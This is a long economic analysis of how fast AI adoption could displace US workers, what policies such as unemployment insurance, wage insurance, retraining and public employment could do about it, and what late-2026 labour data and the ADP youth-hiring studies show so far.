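Still, adoption cannot keep the same pace, because a tenfold increase from 25% of businesses would exceed 100%. The two measures also capture different kinds of progress. When a better model comes out, a law firm that already uses AI may give it far more work, but the Census Bureau still counts one firm using AI. Heavier use by firms that already have AI could therefore displace workers without much change in the adoption rate.

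A longer time horizon doesn't make a model reliable enough to replace someone, because the horizon is usually measured at a 50% success rate. An employer could rarely accept a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong. METR also measures horizons largely on software tasks whose answers a computer can check, whereas much office work depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

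The gap between benchmark scores and real work can be large even inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmark scores with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. The projections implied that by September the best models should complete tasks of nearly 27 hours with 80% success. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's records was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. That comparison is probably too harsh, because some real research tasks may be impossible for anyone, and the 27-hour figure is projected from another index, not measured by METR. OpenAI's own November report shows rapid improvement on real work too. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

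### The case for slow adoption

Employers can take decades to replace people with a machine that already works. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, finance professor Raghuram Rajan points out that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last American telephone operator kept working until the 1980s. He presumably means operators who connected ordinary calls by hand, since phone companies employed others for longer. Rajan expects inertia to slow AI adoption similarly outside a few industries such as software.

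The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross have studied why the change took so long. Inventors had developed automatic switching by the 1890s, but AT&T, which ran most of the network, began to adopt it only in the late 1910s. Nearly every other part of the company had developed around the hand-operated switchboard, so AT&T had to adapt the rest of the system before it could switch calls by machine. At first the machines were worth their cost only in large cities.

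Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T automated more than half of the US telephone network. The change was gradual nationally but abrupt in any one city, because an exchange switched to dialling all at once and no longer needed most of its operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who entered the job market afterwards were as likely to have work as before, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. But ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid jobs or not working.

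Companies adopting AI face some of the same problems. An insurer that automates claims may have to change how it keeps records, supervises staff and handles complaints. It also remains liable for mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. Customers want someone to answer for the result, and Rajan thinks this favours established companies with trusted procedures, even if their technology is old.

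Hartley and colleagues found that office and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure would predict, while managers use it more. They suggest that regulations, workplace norms or personal preference may explain such differences. Office and administrative jobs are among those that forecasters most often expect AI to eliminate, so slow adoption there would greatly affect unemployment.

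Companies that adopt AI may still keep their staff. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares a job to a sandwich whose meat shrinks while its bun grows. AI does more of the central task, and people spend more time checking and supervising its work. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers may keep people for less respectable reasons, such as wanting subordinates to boss around and someone to share the blame. These are guesses about motives, and a company under pressure to cut costs might overrule such a manager.

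### The case for fast adoption

AT&T had to build and install machinery in every exchange it automated. An employer can give its staff a new AI model over the internet, on the computers they already have, and companies that already use AI can switch to a better model in days. AI needs huge data centres, but a few firms build those for everyone else. AT&T also had little competition, whereas a company that leaves its claims department unchanged today may lose customers to a rival that automates and cuts its prices.

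AI agents could speed up adoption further. A chatbot can draft a letter, but a claims handler still has to read the file, ask for the draft, check it and update the records. An agent is software that does all these steps by itself. If agents become reliable, an employer can hand over the whole task without changing how each employee works, which removes part of the reorganisation that slowed AT&T. Because pay is much of the cost of running an office, the employer could also cut jobs quickly once it trusted the software.

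The adoption data so far fit the slow case better, because after four years of ChatGPT and its rivals most businesses still report no use of AI. But adoption is growing rapidly among large firms, which employ a large share of American workers. A few thousand decisions to replace staff with agents could therefore displace many people before most small firms had adopted AI.

For the unemployment rate, T is the time employers take to cut jobs, which may be much shorter than the time they take to adopt AI. A company could spend five years testing agents, connecting them to its records and training supervisors, then close a department in a month.

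### Six to 16 million changes of occupation

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, expects about 11 million US workers in shrinking occupations to need new ones by 2035 (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026, *Workforce in motion*). The figure ranges from 6 million to 16 million depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how this affects demand for workers. Faster adoption therefore displaces more workers and gives the economy less time to absorb them.

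None of these numbers would come close to tripling unemployment if the moves were spread evenly over ten years. If each job search took a year, 6 million displaced workers would add about 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate, 11 million about 0.6 and 16 million about 0.9. If searches took two years, 16 million would add 1.9 points.

Some of these workers could conceivably search for two years. Only about one in seven US workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, according to Ramírez and colleagues, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential such as a licence or degree. An office clerk who wants to become a nurse may need years of study, though she wouldn't count as unemployed while she was a full-time student and not looking for work.

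McKinsey's reassuring conclusion depends on new jobs arriving in time. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that automation will reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs over the decade, while growth elsewhere will add more than 40 million. If both changes were steady but the new jobs came a year late, the economy would at worst be about 3.6 million jobs short, or 2% of the labour force. A four-year delay would leave it more than 14 million short, enough to triple unemployment if everyone affected kept looking for work. This is only a rough illustration, since much of the loss and growth would happen within the same occupations, but a net gain in jobs over ten years does not rule out a few years of high unemployment within that period.

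### Why the layoffs may wait for a recession

Past automation did not replace workers at an even pace, although assuming an even pace over ten years makes the calculation easier. In October 2026 Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs published a study of how technology has replaced workers over several decades. He found that it caused limited disruption when the economy was healthy and much more when growth slowed, as Lichtenberg reported. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady during expansions. It fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never returned to its previous level.

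Briggs measured the effect in two ways:

- Across industries, the usual rise in unemployment of 0.3 to 0.4 points for each 1% gain in productivity was 0.1 to 0.2 points larger when the national unemployment rate was already rising.
- Across 25 occupations that technology disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every point that the national unemployment rate rose.

The second result implies that a recession that raised unemployment by five percentage points would reduce employment in such occupations by an extra 20%, compared with an average fall of 25%. Goldman attributes this to companies using recessions to reorganise and lay off staff in their less productive areas. A firm with growing sales has less reason to go through the disruption.

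Automation may not have caused all these losses, because recessions hit factories hard with or without new machines, and many routine jobs were in factories. But an ordinary recession cannot easily explain why the jobs did not come back.

Briggs's numbers alone make only a modest difference. If AI raises productivity by 1.5% a year, a recession would increase AI's effect on unemployment from about 0.5 percentage points to between 0.6 and 0.9. The danger is that companies would delay reorganising until a recession. If, in one recession year, they achieved a third of the 15% productivity gain that Goldman expects, AI would add 2 to 3 percentage points to unemployment.

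That would come on top of the recession. Unemployment rose by 5.4 points from its 2006 average to its peak in October 2009. The same rise from 4.2% would take it to 9.6%, and AI would have to add only 3 more points to triple it. By the formula at the start of this section, AI could add those points by displacing 4 to 5% of the labour force within a year, if job searches took one to two years. That is about half the displacement Goldman expects over the whole transition.

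Such a combination is possible but far from certain. Unemployment has reached 10% in only three episodes since 1948. The rise after 2006 also included people who lost their jobs to the automation of that time, so adding the two effects counts some automation losses twice. Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027. Lichtenberg reports that it expects layoffs to stay low for about another year, with AI displacement having "a larger impact in subsequent years".

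Goldman would expect few layoffs during an expansion, but so would Narayanan if AI mostly changes jobs without eliminating them. The next recession should help distinguish between these views, especially if office jobs disappear and do not return in the recovery.

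## How much could policy change the answer?

Most projections of AI unemployment hold government policy fixed. The model of Korinek and colleagues includes no policy response, and CBO assumes current law will stay in place. Goldman Sachs's half-point estimate is a partial exception because it comes from decades in which the Federal Reserve cut interest rates and Congress extended benefits when unemployment rose, so it already reflects a typical policy response.

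A policy can lower the unemployment rate by reducing job losses, helping people find work sooner, or persuading people without jobs to stop looking.

### Spending and interest rates

When people spend less, employers in nearly every industry sell less and lay off staff. The Federal Reserve can respond by cutting interest rates, which makes mortgages, car loans and business investment cheaper. Congress can spend more or cut taxes.

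Congress and the Federal Reserve both tried to lower unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2010 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2009 stimulus law, which cost about $800 billion, had lowered the unemployment rate by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points that summer. The Federal Reserve had already cut its main interest rate almost to zero, so it bought bonds to bring down longer-term rates. Its economists Eric Engen, Thomas Laubach and David Reifschneider estimated that these extra measures had their largest effect in early 2015, when they lowered unemployment by 1.25 points.

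Interest rate cuts do much less to reduce unemployment caused by a mismatch of skills. Suppose insurers have replaced their claims handlers with AI while builders are short of electricians. A rate cut leads people to order more houses, and builders compete harder for the same electricians. Wages and house prices rise, but the claims handlers still lack the training to do electrical work. The Federal Reserve would have to stop cutting once inflation picked up. Lower rates would also make it cheaper to invest in AI. The cut would still help somewhat, because employers who can't find trained staff become more willing to train people.

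AI could cause both a mismatch between workers and jobs and a shortage of demand. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population, who save much of it. The economists warn that spending could then fall short year after year, not only in recessions. Government spending could fill that gap, but it would have to continue indefinitely, unlike the stimulus of 2009.

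### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance typically pays laid-off workers about half their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Benefits lower the unemployment rate by keeping people spending, which protects other people's jobs, but they also raise it by letting people search longer for work. Older US studies found that each extra week of available benefits lengthened the average spell of unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 weeks. Another 26 weeks of benefits would therefore lengthen the average spell by about three to five weeks.

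After 2008, Congress extended unemployment benefits to as long as 99 weeks. Jesse Rothstein estimated that this raised the unemployment rate by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in early 2011, and that at least half of the increase came from people who would otherwise have stopped looking for work. Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues concluded instead that the extensions explained most of the lasting rise in unemployment, because employers create fewer jobs when workers can hold out for better pay.

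The smaller estimates look more reliable. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis studied states that received longer benefits only because early unemployment figures were wrong, so a weaker economy could not explain the difference. They found that longer benefits raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Similarly, when many states ended the extra pandemic benefits ahead of schedule in 2021, Kyle Coombs and colleagues found that only about one more person found work for every eight who lost benefits.

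Longer unemployment benefits would greatly reduce hardship but do little to lower the official unemployment rate, and might raise it slightly by weakening the incentive to work. That disincentive would matter even less in a lasting shortage of jobs, as Marinescu (2025) argues in *Resilient by Design*. She would extend benefits and retraining if the shock is short, and move towards a guaranteed income if joblessness persists.

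The present system would miss many of the people AI might affect. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes gaps in who qualifies, how much they get and for how long:

- Most new graduates do not qualify, because they lack about a year of earnings. Nor do most freelancers and other self-employed people, who numbered about 16.5 million in 2025.
- In 2022 almost three-quarters of the unemployed people who might have qualified did not apply.
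- Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages.
- Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay for at most 12 weeks.

Florida's maximum unemployment benefit is $275 a week, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, so a worker there can collect no more than $3,300 in total. A federal programme adds 13 to 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment, but the rules that activate it work so badly that Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times.

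Congress can expand unemployment insurance quickly. In 2020 it added the self-employed and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88%, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. The share was 90% in California but 25% in Florida.

### Wage insurance and retraining

When people lose a job and take one that pays less, wage insurance covers part of the difference for a limited time. The payments start only when someone is back at work, so they reward a quick return. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, offered this to people aged 50 and over, paying half of the lost wages for up to two years.

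Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. Eligible workers were roughly 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The scheme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) recommends wage insurance but acknowledges that trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

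The evidence on retraining is more mixed. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica found that, in the fourth year after losing their jobs, people in Trade Adjustment Assistance earned about $3,300 less than similar workers outside it. Hyman later found a much better result by comparing workers whose applications went to lenient government investigators with those whose applications went to stricter ones. This comparison is fairer because chance largely decided who received help. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the annual gain had disappeared by the end. Hyman suspects that technology kept changing which skills employers wanted, which would be a serious problem with AI.

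Training works best when it leads to particular jobs that employers need to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of 12 to 34%. But those programmes screened applicants for suitability, and most served people on low incomes rather than former professionals such as accountants. Trainees also stop looking for work during the course, so a large programme might temporarily reduce unemployment partly because they are no longer counted in the labour force.

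Wage insurance and training would still help after a lasting fall in demand for office work if other occupations were hiring, but neither can help much if AI leaves people without other jobs to move into.

### Shorter hours, earlier retirement and public jobs

Under a short-time work scheme, an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some workers, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany used such a scheme heavily in 2009. Alexander Hijzen and Danielle Venn of the OECD estimated that it saved about 235,000 jobs, or roughly half a percent of the labour force.

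That success depended on orders coming back. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's scheme saved many jobs while the subsidy lasted but had no long-term effect on employment, and that it kept workers in less productive firms. In 2020, the US Paycheck Protection Program lent businesses money that they did not have to repay if they kept their staff. David Autor and colleagues estimated that it preserved 2 to 3 million years of employment, at a cost of $169,000 to $258,000 per year of employment. If AI had permanently taken over the work, such schemes would only postpone the layoffs, although postponing some of them would lower peak unemployment.

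Permanently shortening the working week has a poor record at protecting jobs when weekly pay stays the same, because each hour of work becomes more expensive. France cut its standard week from 40 to 39 hours in 1982. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz estimated that 2 to 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs as a result.

The effect of earlier retirement on the unemployment rate depends on who retires and whether employers refill their jobs. Suppose unemployment is 12.6% and 1.7 million employed people retire early. If employers give all their jobs to unemployed people, the rate falls to 11.7%. If AI takes over the jobs instead, the rate rises slightly, to 12.7%, because the labour force shrinks while the number of unemployed people stays the same. If the 1.7 million early retirees were themselves unemployed, the rate would fall to 11.7% without any change in the number of jobs. They might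 still welcome retirement. Dynan and colleagues cite a German study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired.

The government could also employ people itself. The Works Progress Administration, a relief agency of the 1930s, employed more than 3 million people at its peak in 1938, about 6% of the labour force. The usual figures for that decade count relief workers as unemployed. The economist Michael Darby counted them as employed, which lowered the 1936 unemployment rate from 16.9% to 9.9%.

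A government programme that employed 6% of today's labour force would provide about 10 million jobs and lower a 12.6% unemployment rate to about 6.6%. This is by far the largest effect of any policy discussed here, and it would last as long as the government kept paying. Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people rather than jobs in construction, which now requires skilled workers and expensive equipment. Creating 10 million jobs would be hard, though, because they have to suit people without long training and must not replace private jobs.

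### Taxes and rules that slow automation

The American tax system encourages companies to buy machines instead of hiring people. CBO puts the tax rate on new investment in equipment at about 6%, while payroll taxes alone add roughly 15% to the cost of labour. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo used a model to estimate that rebalancing these taxes could raise employment by about 4%. That would be 6.5 million jobs today, although some would go to people outside the labour force.

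*A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (Santens, 2026) describes an argument by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas for taxing automation directly. A company that replaces its staff keeps all the savings, but when its former workers spend less, most of the lost sales fall on other companies. Each company therefore has a reason to automate even if all of them end up with fewer customers. A tax could make companies take those lost sales into account.

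The argument for taxing automation is weaker when displaced workers soon find other jobs, since their spending then recovers. The government would also have to decide what counts as automation, and a high tax would delay useful services as well as layoffs. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, would rather influence what companies build, and favour AI that makes people's skills more valuable.

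Rules against dismissals can slow displacement too, but they make employers more cautious about hiring. A 2006 study by Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab found that when US state courts made it easier for workers to sue over dismissal, the share of people with jobs fell by 0.8 to 1.6%. Economists have no comparable measurement of the effect of a limit on AI. By the speed formula, a limit that spread Goldman's 9% displacement over five years instead of three would lower peak unemployment by about one percentage point.

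### Plans for large job losses

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, combines many of these policies and ties them to the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, easier licensing, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
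| 2 | About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment insurance, payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job, rules on the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, public investment in work such as care and teaching, possibly a basic income and new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |

A tripling to 12.6% would be between the second and third tiers, or in the third if "historical peaks" excludes the Depression and the pandemic. The company says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the third tier.

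The unemployment rate is an awkward trigger because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, large job losses raise the rate only to about 6.2%, not far above the first tier. Anthropic wants governments to watch labor force participation and wages as well, but sets no thresholds for them.

If rules to slow displacement took effect only once unemployment reached 10%, about 10 million more people would already be out of work. Anthropic argues that the rules must apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to its rivals. That is a fair point about competition, but it also lets a company that sells AI support restraint in principle while continuing to expand.

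*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes a new, simpler form of insurance for workers whom AI displaces. The cost of insuring these workers depends mostly on how many there are and how much income they lose. If AI displaces 1.5 million people a year, as Goldman expects, and each goes from a $60,000 job to a $50,000 one, paying them half the difference for two years would cost $10,000 each, or $15 billion a year. Supporting people who find no job at all would cost far more.

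Representative Greg Casar (The American Prospect, 2026) proposes taxing AI to pay for a mass employment programme. Solon and Gramm (2026), by contrast, argue that past efforts to ease such transitions did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else. The weaker evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance support their claim, but the wage insurance results do not.

### Would the money be there?

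AI could make the government richer while putting people out of work. Federal debt is about 101% of GDP, and CBO projects that it will reach 175% in thirty years. The table shows how Dynan and colleagues' scenarios would change that projection if Congress left current policies unchanged.

| Scenario | Debt after thirty years, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| CBO's projection | 175% |
| Faster growth, shared evenly | 136% |
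| Faster growth, all gains to the richest fifth, with or without modest job losses | 126% |
| Growth twice as much faster, large job losses, all gains to capital | 126% |
| The same, but gains shared between capital and well-paid workers | 81% |

Debt falls no further in the fourth row than in the third, even though AI adds twice as much to growth, because the government taxes capital lightly. The economists assume a rate of 15% on the extra capital income, compared with 25.9% on the average income of the richest fifth. Wenger (2026) notes in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* that taxes on labour provide two-thirds of federal revenue. A shift of income from wages to profits would therefore weaken the budget just as more people needed help.

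Much of the improvement may also never happen. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than GDP, but Congress has usually let most kinds of spending outside the big pension and health programmes grow with GDP.

None of the scenarios includes a tripling of unemployment, but a rough calculation shows what supporting the additional unemployed might cost. Paying $30,000 a year to each of the 14.7 million additional unemployed people would cost about $440 billion. In the scenario with large job losses, GDP is about 9% higher after ten years. A 15% tax on a gain of that size in today's economy would raise about $430 billion, almost enough to pay for the benefits. If the layoffs came before the growth, the government would have to borrow at first. A universal basic income that paid everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much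 as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest.

### What Congress has done

By May 2026, Congress had done little to prepare for potential AI job losses (Casselman, 2026). Trade Adjustment Assistance has lapsed, and workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot join it. Kentucky, Iowa and several other states have reduced the number of weeks they pay unemployment benefits.

Two measures in the 2025 budget law might help a little. The law created investment accounts for newborn children, which Anthropic wants to extend to adults, and opened federal Pell grants to job-training courses as short as eight weeks. But it also made deep cuts to food assistance and to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, on which many unemployed people rely.

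A more direct response is before Congress. The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act would make every state offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, raise payments and cover more part-time workers, according to *Expand Unemployment Insurance for People Out of Work* by NELP, a workers' rights group that supports the bill.

### How much a shorter search would lower the peak

In the earlier case, unemployment triples because AI displaces about 16% of the labour force over three years (some 770,000 people a month) and job searches last two years on average. The table shows how high unemployment would peak if policy shortened the search and nothing else changed.

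| Average search | Rise in unemployment | Peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8.4 points | 12.6% |
| 21 months | 7.7 points | 11.9% |
| 18 months | 7.0 points | 11.2% |
| 12 months | 5.1 points | 9.3% |

Cutting the job search by a quarter, from 24 months to 18, lowers the rise in unemployment by only a sixth, because many of the people who lose their jobs late in the three years are still looking for work when unemployment peaks in either case.

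The wage insurance study suggests how much policy might achieve. If displaced workers take two years on average to find a job, they are employed for about 37% of the first two years. Raising that share by 8 percentage points, the low end of the study's range, is equivalent to shortening the average search to 18 months. Raising it by 17 points is equivalent to shortening the search to about 13 months, and would lower the peak unemployment rate to 9.8%.

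Those effects would probably shrink in a national programme. The study covered a small group of older workers, whose success hardly affected anyone else's chances. If millions of people had the same incentive, they would compete for the same vacancies. In a French trial of job-search help for young graduates, Crépon and colleagues found that some of the gains came at the expense of graduates who got no help. If half of the 8-point gain disappeared this way, the average search would last about 21 months and unemployment would still peak at 11.9%. To keep the peak below 10%, policy would have to shorten the average search to less than 14 months.

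## What do US employment data show so far?

So far, the US unemployment rate shows no sign that AI is putting large numbers of people out of work. The clearest warning is that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

### The labour market in late 2026

| Measure | Latest figure | Month |
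|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | November |
| Participation rate | 61.8% | November |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | 80.7% | November |
| Unemployment, ages 20 to 24 | 7.5% | October |
| Unemployment, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.6% | October |
| Job openings, share of all posts | 4.6% | October |
| New hires in the month, share of jobs | 3.4% | October |
| Layoffs and dismissals in the month, share of jobs | 1.0% | October |
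| Resignations in the month, share of jobs | 2.1% | October |

Employers are neither hiring nor laying off many people. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, describes the layoff rate as close to a historic low. Such a market favors people who already have jobs and makes a first job hard to find, with or without AI.

The monthly figures don't separate out recent graduates. Graduates aged 25 and over are less likely to be unemployed than people who stopped at high school (2.6% against 3.8%), but most of these graduates finished studying years ago. The unemployment rate among all 20-to-24-year-olds rose from 7.1% in August to 8.0% in September, then fell to 7.5% in October. These changes are too erratic to show a trend.

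Employment data through October show no collapse in office work. Irwin reports that job openings rose that month by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 269,000 more jobs in professional and business services in October than a year earlier. The information sector, however, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October.

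Low immigration makes the unemployment rate harder to interpret because it slows the growth of the labour force. Measured with consistent population estimates, the labour force grew by 337,000 in a year, after growing by more than 1 million the year before. Rainey wrote that it had shrunk by 1 million, but Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains that this apparent fall arose because the bureau adopted new population estimates in January without revising the earlier months. If another 700,000 people had joined the labour force and none had found work, unemployment would now be about 4.4%. Slow labour force growth could therefore be hiding a rise in unemployment of a few tenths of a point, but nothing close to a tripling.

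### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using the middle measure of Eloundou and colleagues, and compares people of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

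Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if employment had grown as fast as in the other groups. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

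Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread displacement.

They also found that the shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers' likelihood of leaving or losing their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. But firms have cut their hiring of young people much more in exposed occupations.

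The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. In the first group, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell substantially, and the effect weakened steadily with age. In the second, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better than average.

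Even a 19% shortfall adds little to national unemployment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. The 21-point difference in growth amounts to at most 10% × 57% × 21%, or 1.2% of all jobs. Nationally that would be nearly 2 million jobs, and if everyone who missed out on a job were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be a little over a percentage point higher. But only 1.2 million people aged 20 to 24 were unemployed for any reason in October, so either many of those who missed out found other work or stayed in education, or the national shortfall is smaller than the one in ADP's data.

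Even if AI eliminated every exposed job held by someone aged 22 to 25, at most 5.7% of all jobs would disappear. For unemployment to triple, 8.4% of the labour force would have to become unemployed, so AI would also have to put older workers out of work, and they seem unaffected so far.

### Why unemployment among exposed workers has not risen

Peter McCrory of Anthropic used the government's household survey to compare unemployment among people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates with unemployment among people in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen in the first group relative to the second, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*.

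McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. He does not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment by mid-2027. His findings contradict the warnings of Anthropic's own chief executive, so it's hard to accuse him of simply repeating the company's message.

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should have employed a shrinking share of workers. In their article for Brookings, they report that those shares stayed broadly stable.

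Later updates from Yale reached the same conclusion. Early in 2026 the lab described anxiety about AI and jobs as "largely speculative". Fortune (2026) reported this alongside news that Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025, which Amazon blamed on bureaucracy, not AI. For comparison, American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* adds that people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer.

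These findings are compatible with a real fall in youth hiring. Suppose a company employs 100 programmers, and each year ten leave and ten graduates replace them. With AI it needs only five new graduates. A year later it has 95 programmers, and nobody has lost a job. The five graduates it would otherwise have hired might end up as follows:

- One works in a café and counts as employed in a job with low exposure.
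- One starts a master's degree and one moves back home and stops looking, so neither is in the labour force.
- One is looking for work but has never had a job. She counts as unemployed, but the survey gives her no occupation.
- One is looking for work and once had a summer job as a waiter. The survey records the occupation of a person's last job, so he counts as an unemployed waiter.

The unemployment rate for programmers is unchanged, and the rate for waiters has gone up. McCrory's comparison would miss all five graduates, or even suggest that exposed workers were doing relatively well. Yale's measure would show programming shrinking slightly, but not that the whole loss fell on young people. McCrory noted that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had weakened.

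The official count of unemployed people who have never worked would include one of the five graduates. It barely rose between June and October, from 772,000 to 778,000.

Some evidence points to layoffs as well as reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian benefit claims by Benjamin Hyman, Till von Wachter and others, who found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. California has an unusual number of technology companies, so the same may later happen elsewhere, or the problem may be purely local.

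### Other explanations for weak youth hiring

Jobs exposed to AI are better paid than other jobs, more of them need a degree and more can be done from home, so something other than AI may have hurt employment in them after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for one difference at a time.

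| Adjustment | Growth gap, ages 22 to 25 | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Interest rates are the most popular alternative explanation for the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and employers hire less when borrowing is expensive. Yet adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates started to fall. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt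 office jobs.

Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. If those cuts had caused the gap, it should shrink a lot when technology companies are excluded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that excluding them made the estimated gap only slightly smaller, and excluding computer occupations hardly changed it.

The same test helps assess whether a change in tax law explains the gap. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research and software development in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The change would mostly affect technology jobs, but the gap also appears in other jobs. In July 2025, Congress also restored the full deduction for research done in the US, and the gap has widened since then.

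None of the adjustments covers immigration. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* (2025) reports that the Yale and Brookings researchers suggested immigration policy, tariffs and the number of graduates might matter more than AI for the job market as a whole. A shortage of immigrant workers could widen the gap if young Americans took construction or care jobs that immigrants would have filled, because employment in the least exposed jobs would then grow faster. But the shortage would not easily explain why the number of young people in exposed jobs fell. More graduates would not easily explain it either, because they should increase competition for office jobs without reducing how many people have one. Tariffs mainly affect companies that make or sell goods, where exposure to AI is lower.

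Remote work could reduce junior hiring because new recruits learn less when their colleagues are at home, which makes them less attractive to hire. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis with ADP payroll data and still found an effect of AI exposure. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from job adverts and online professional profiles.

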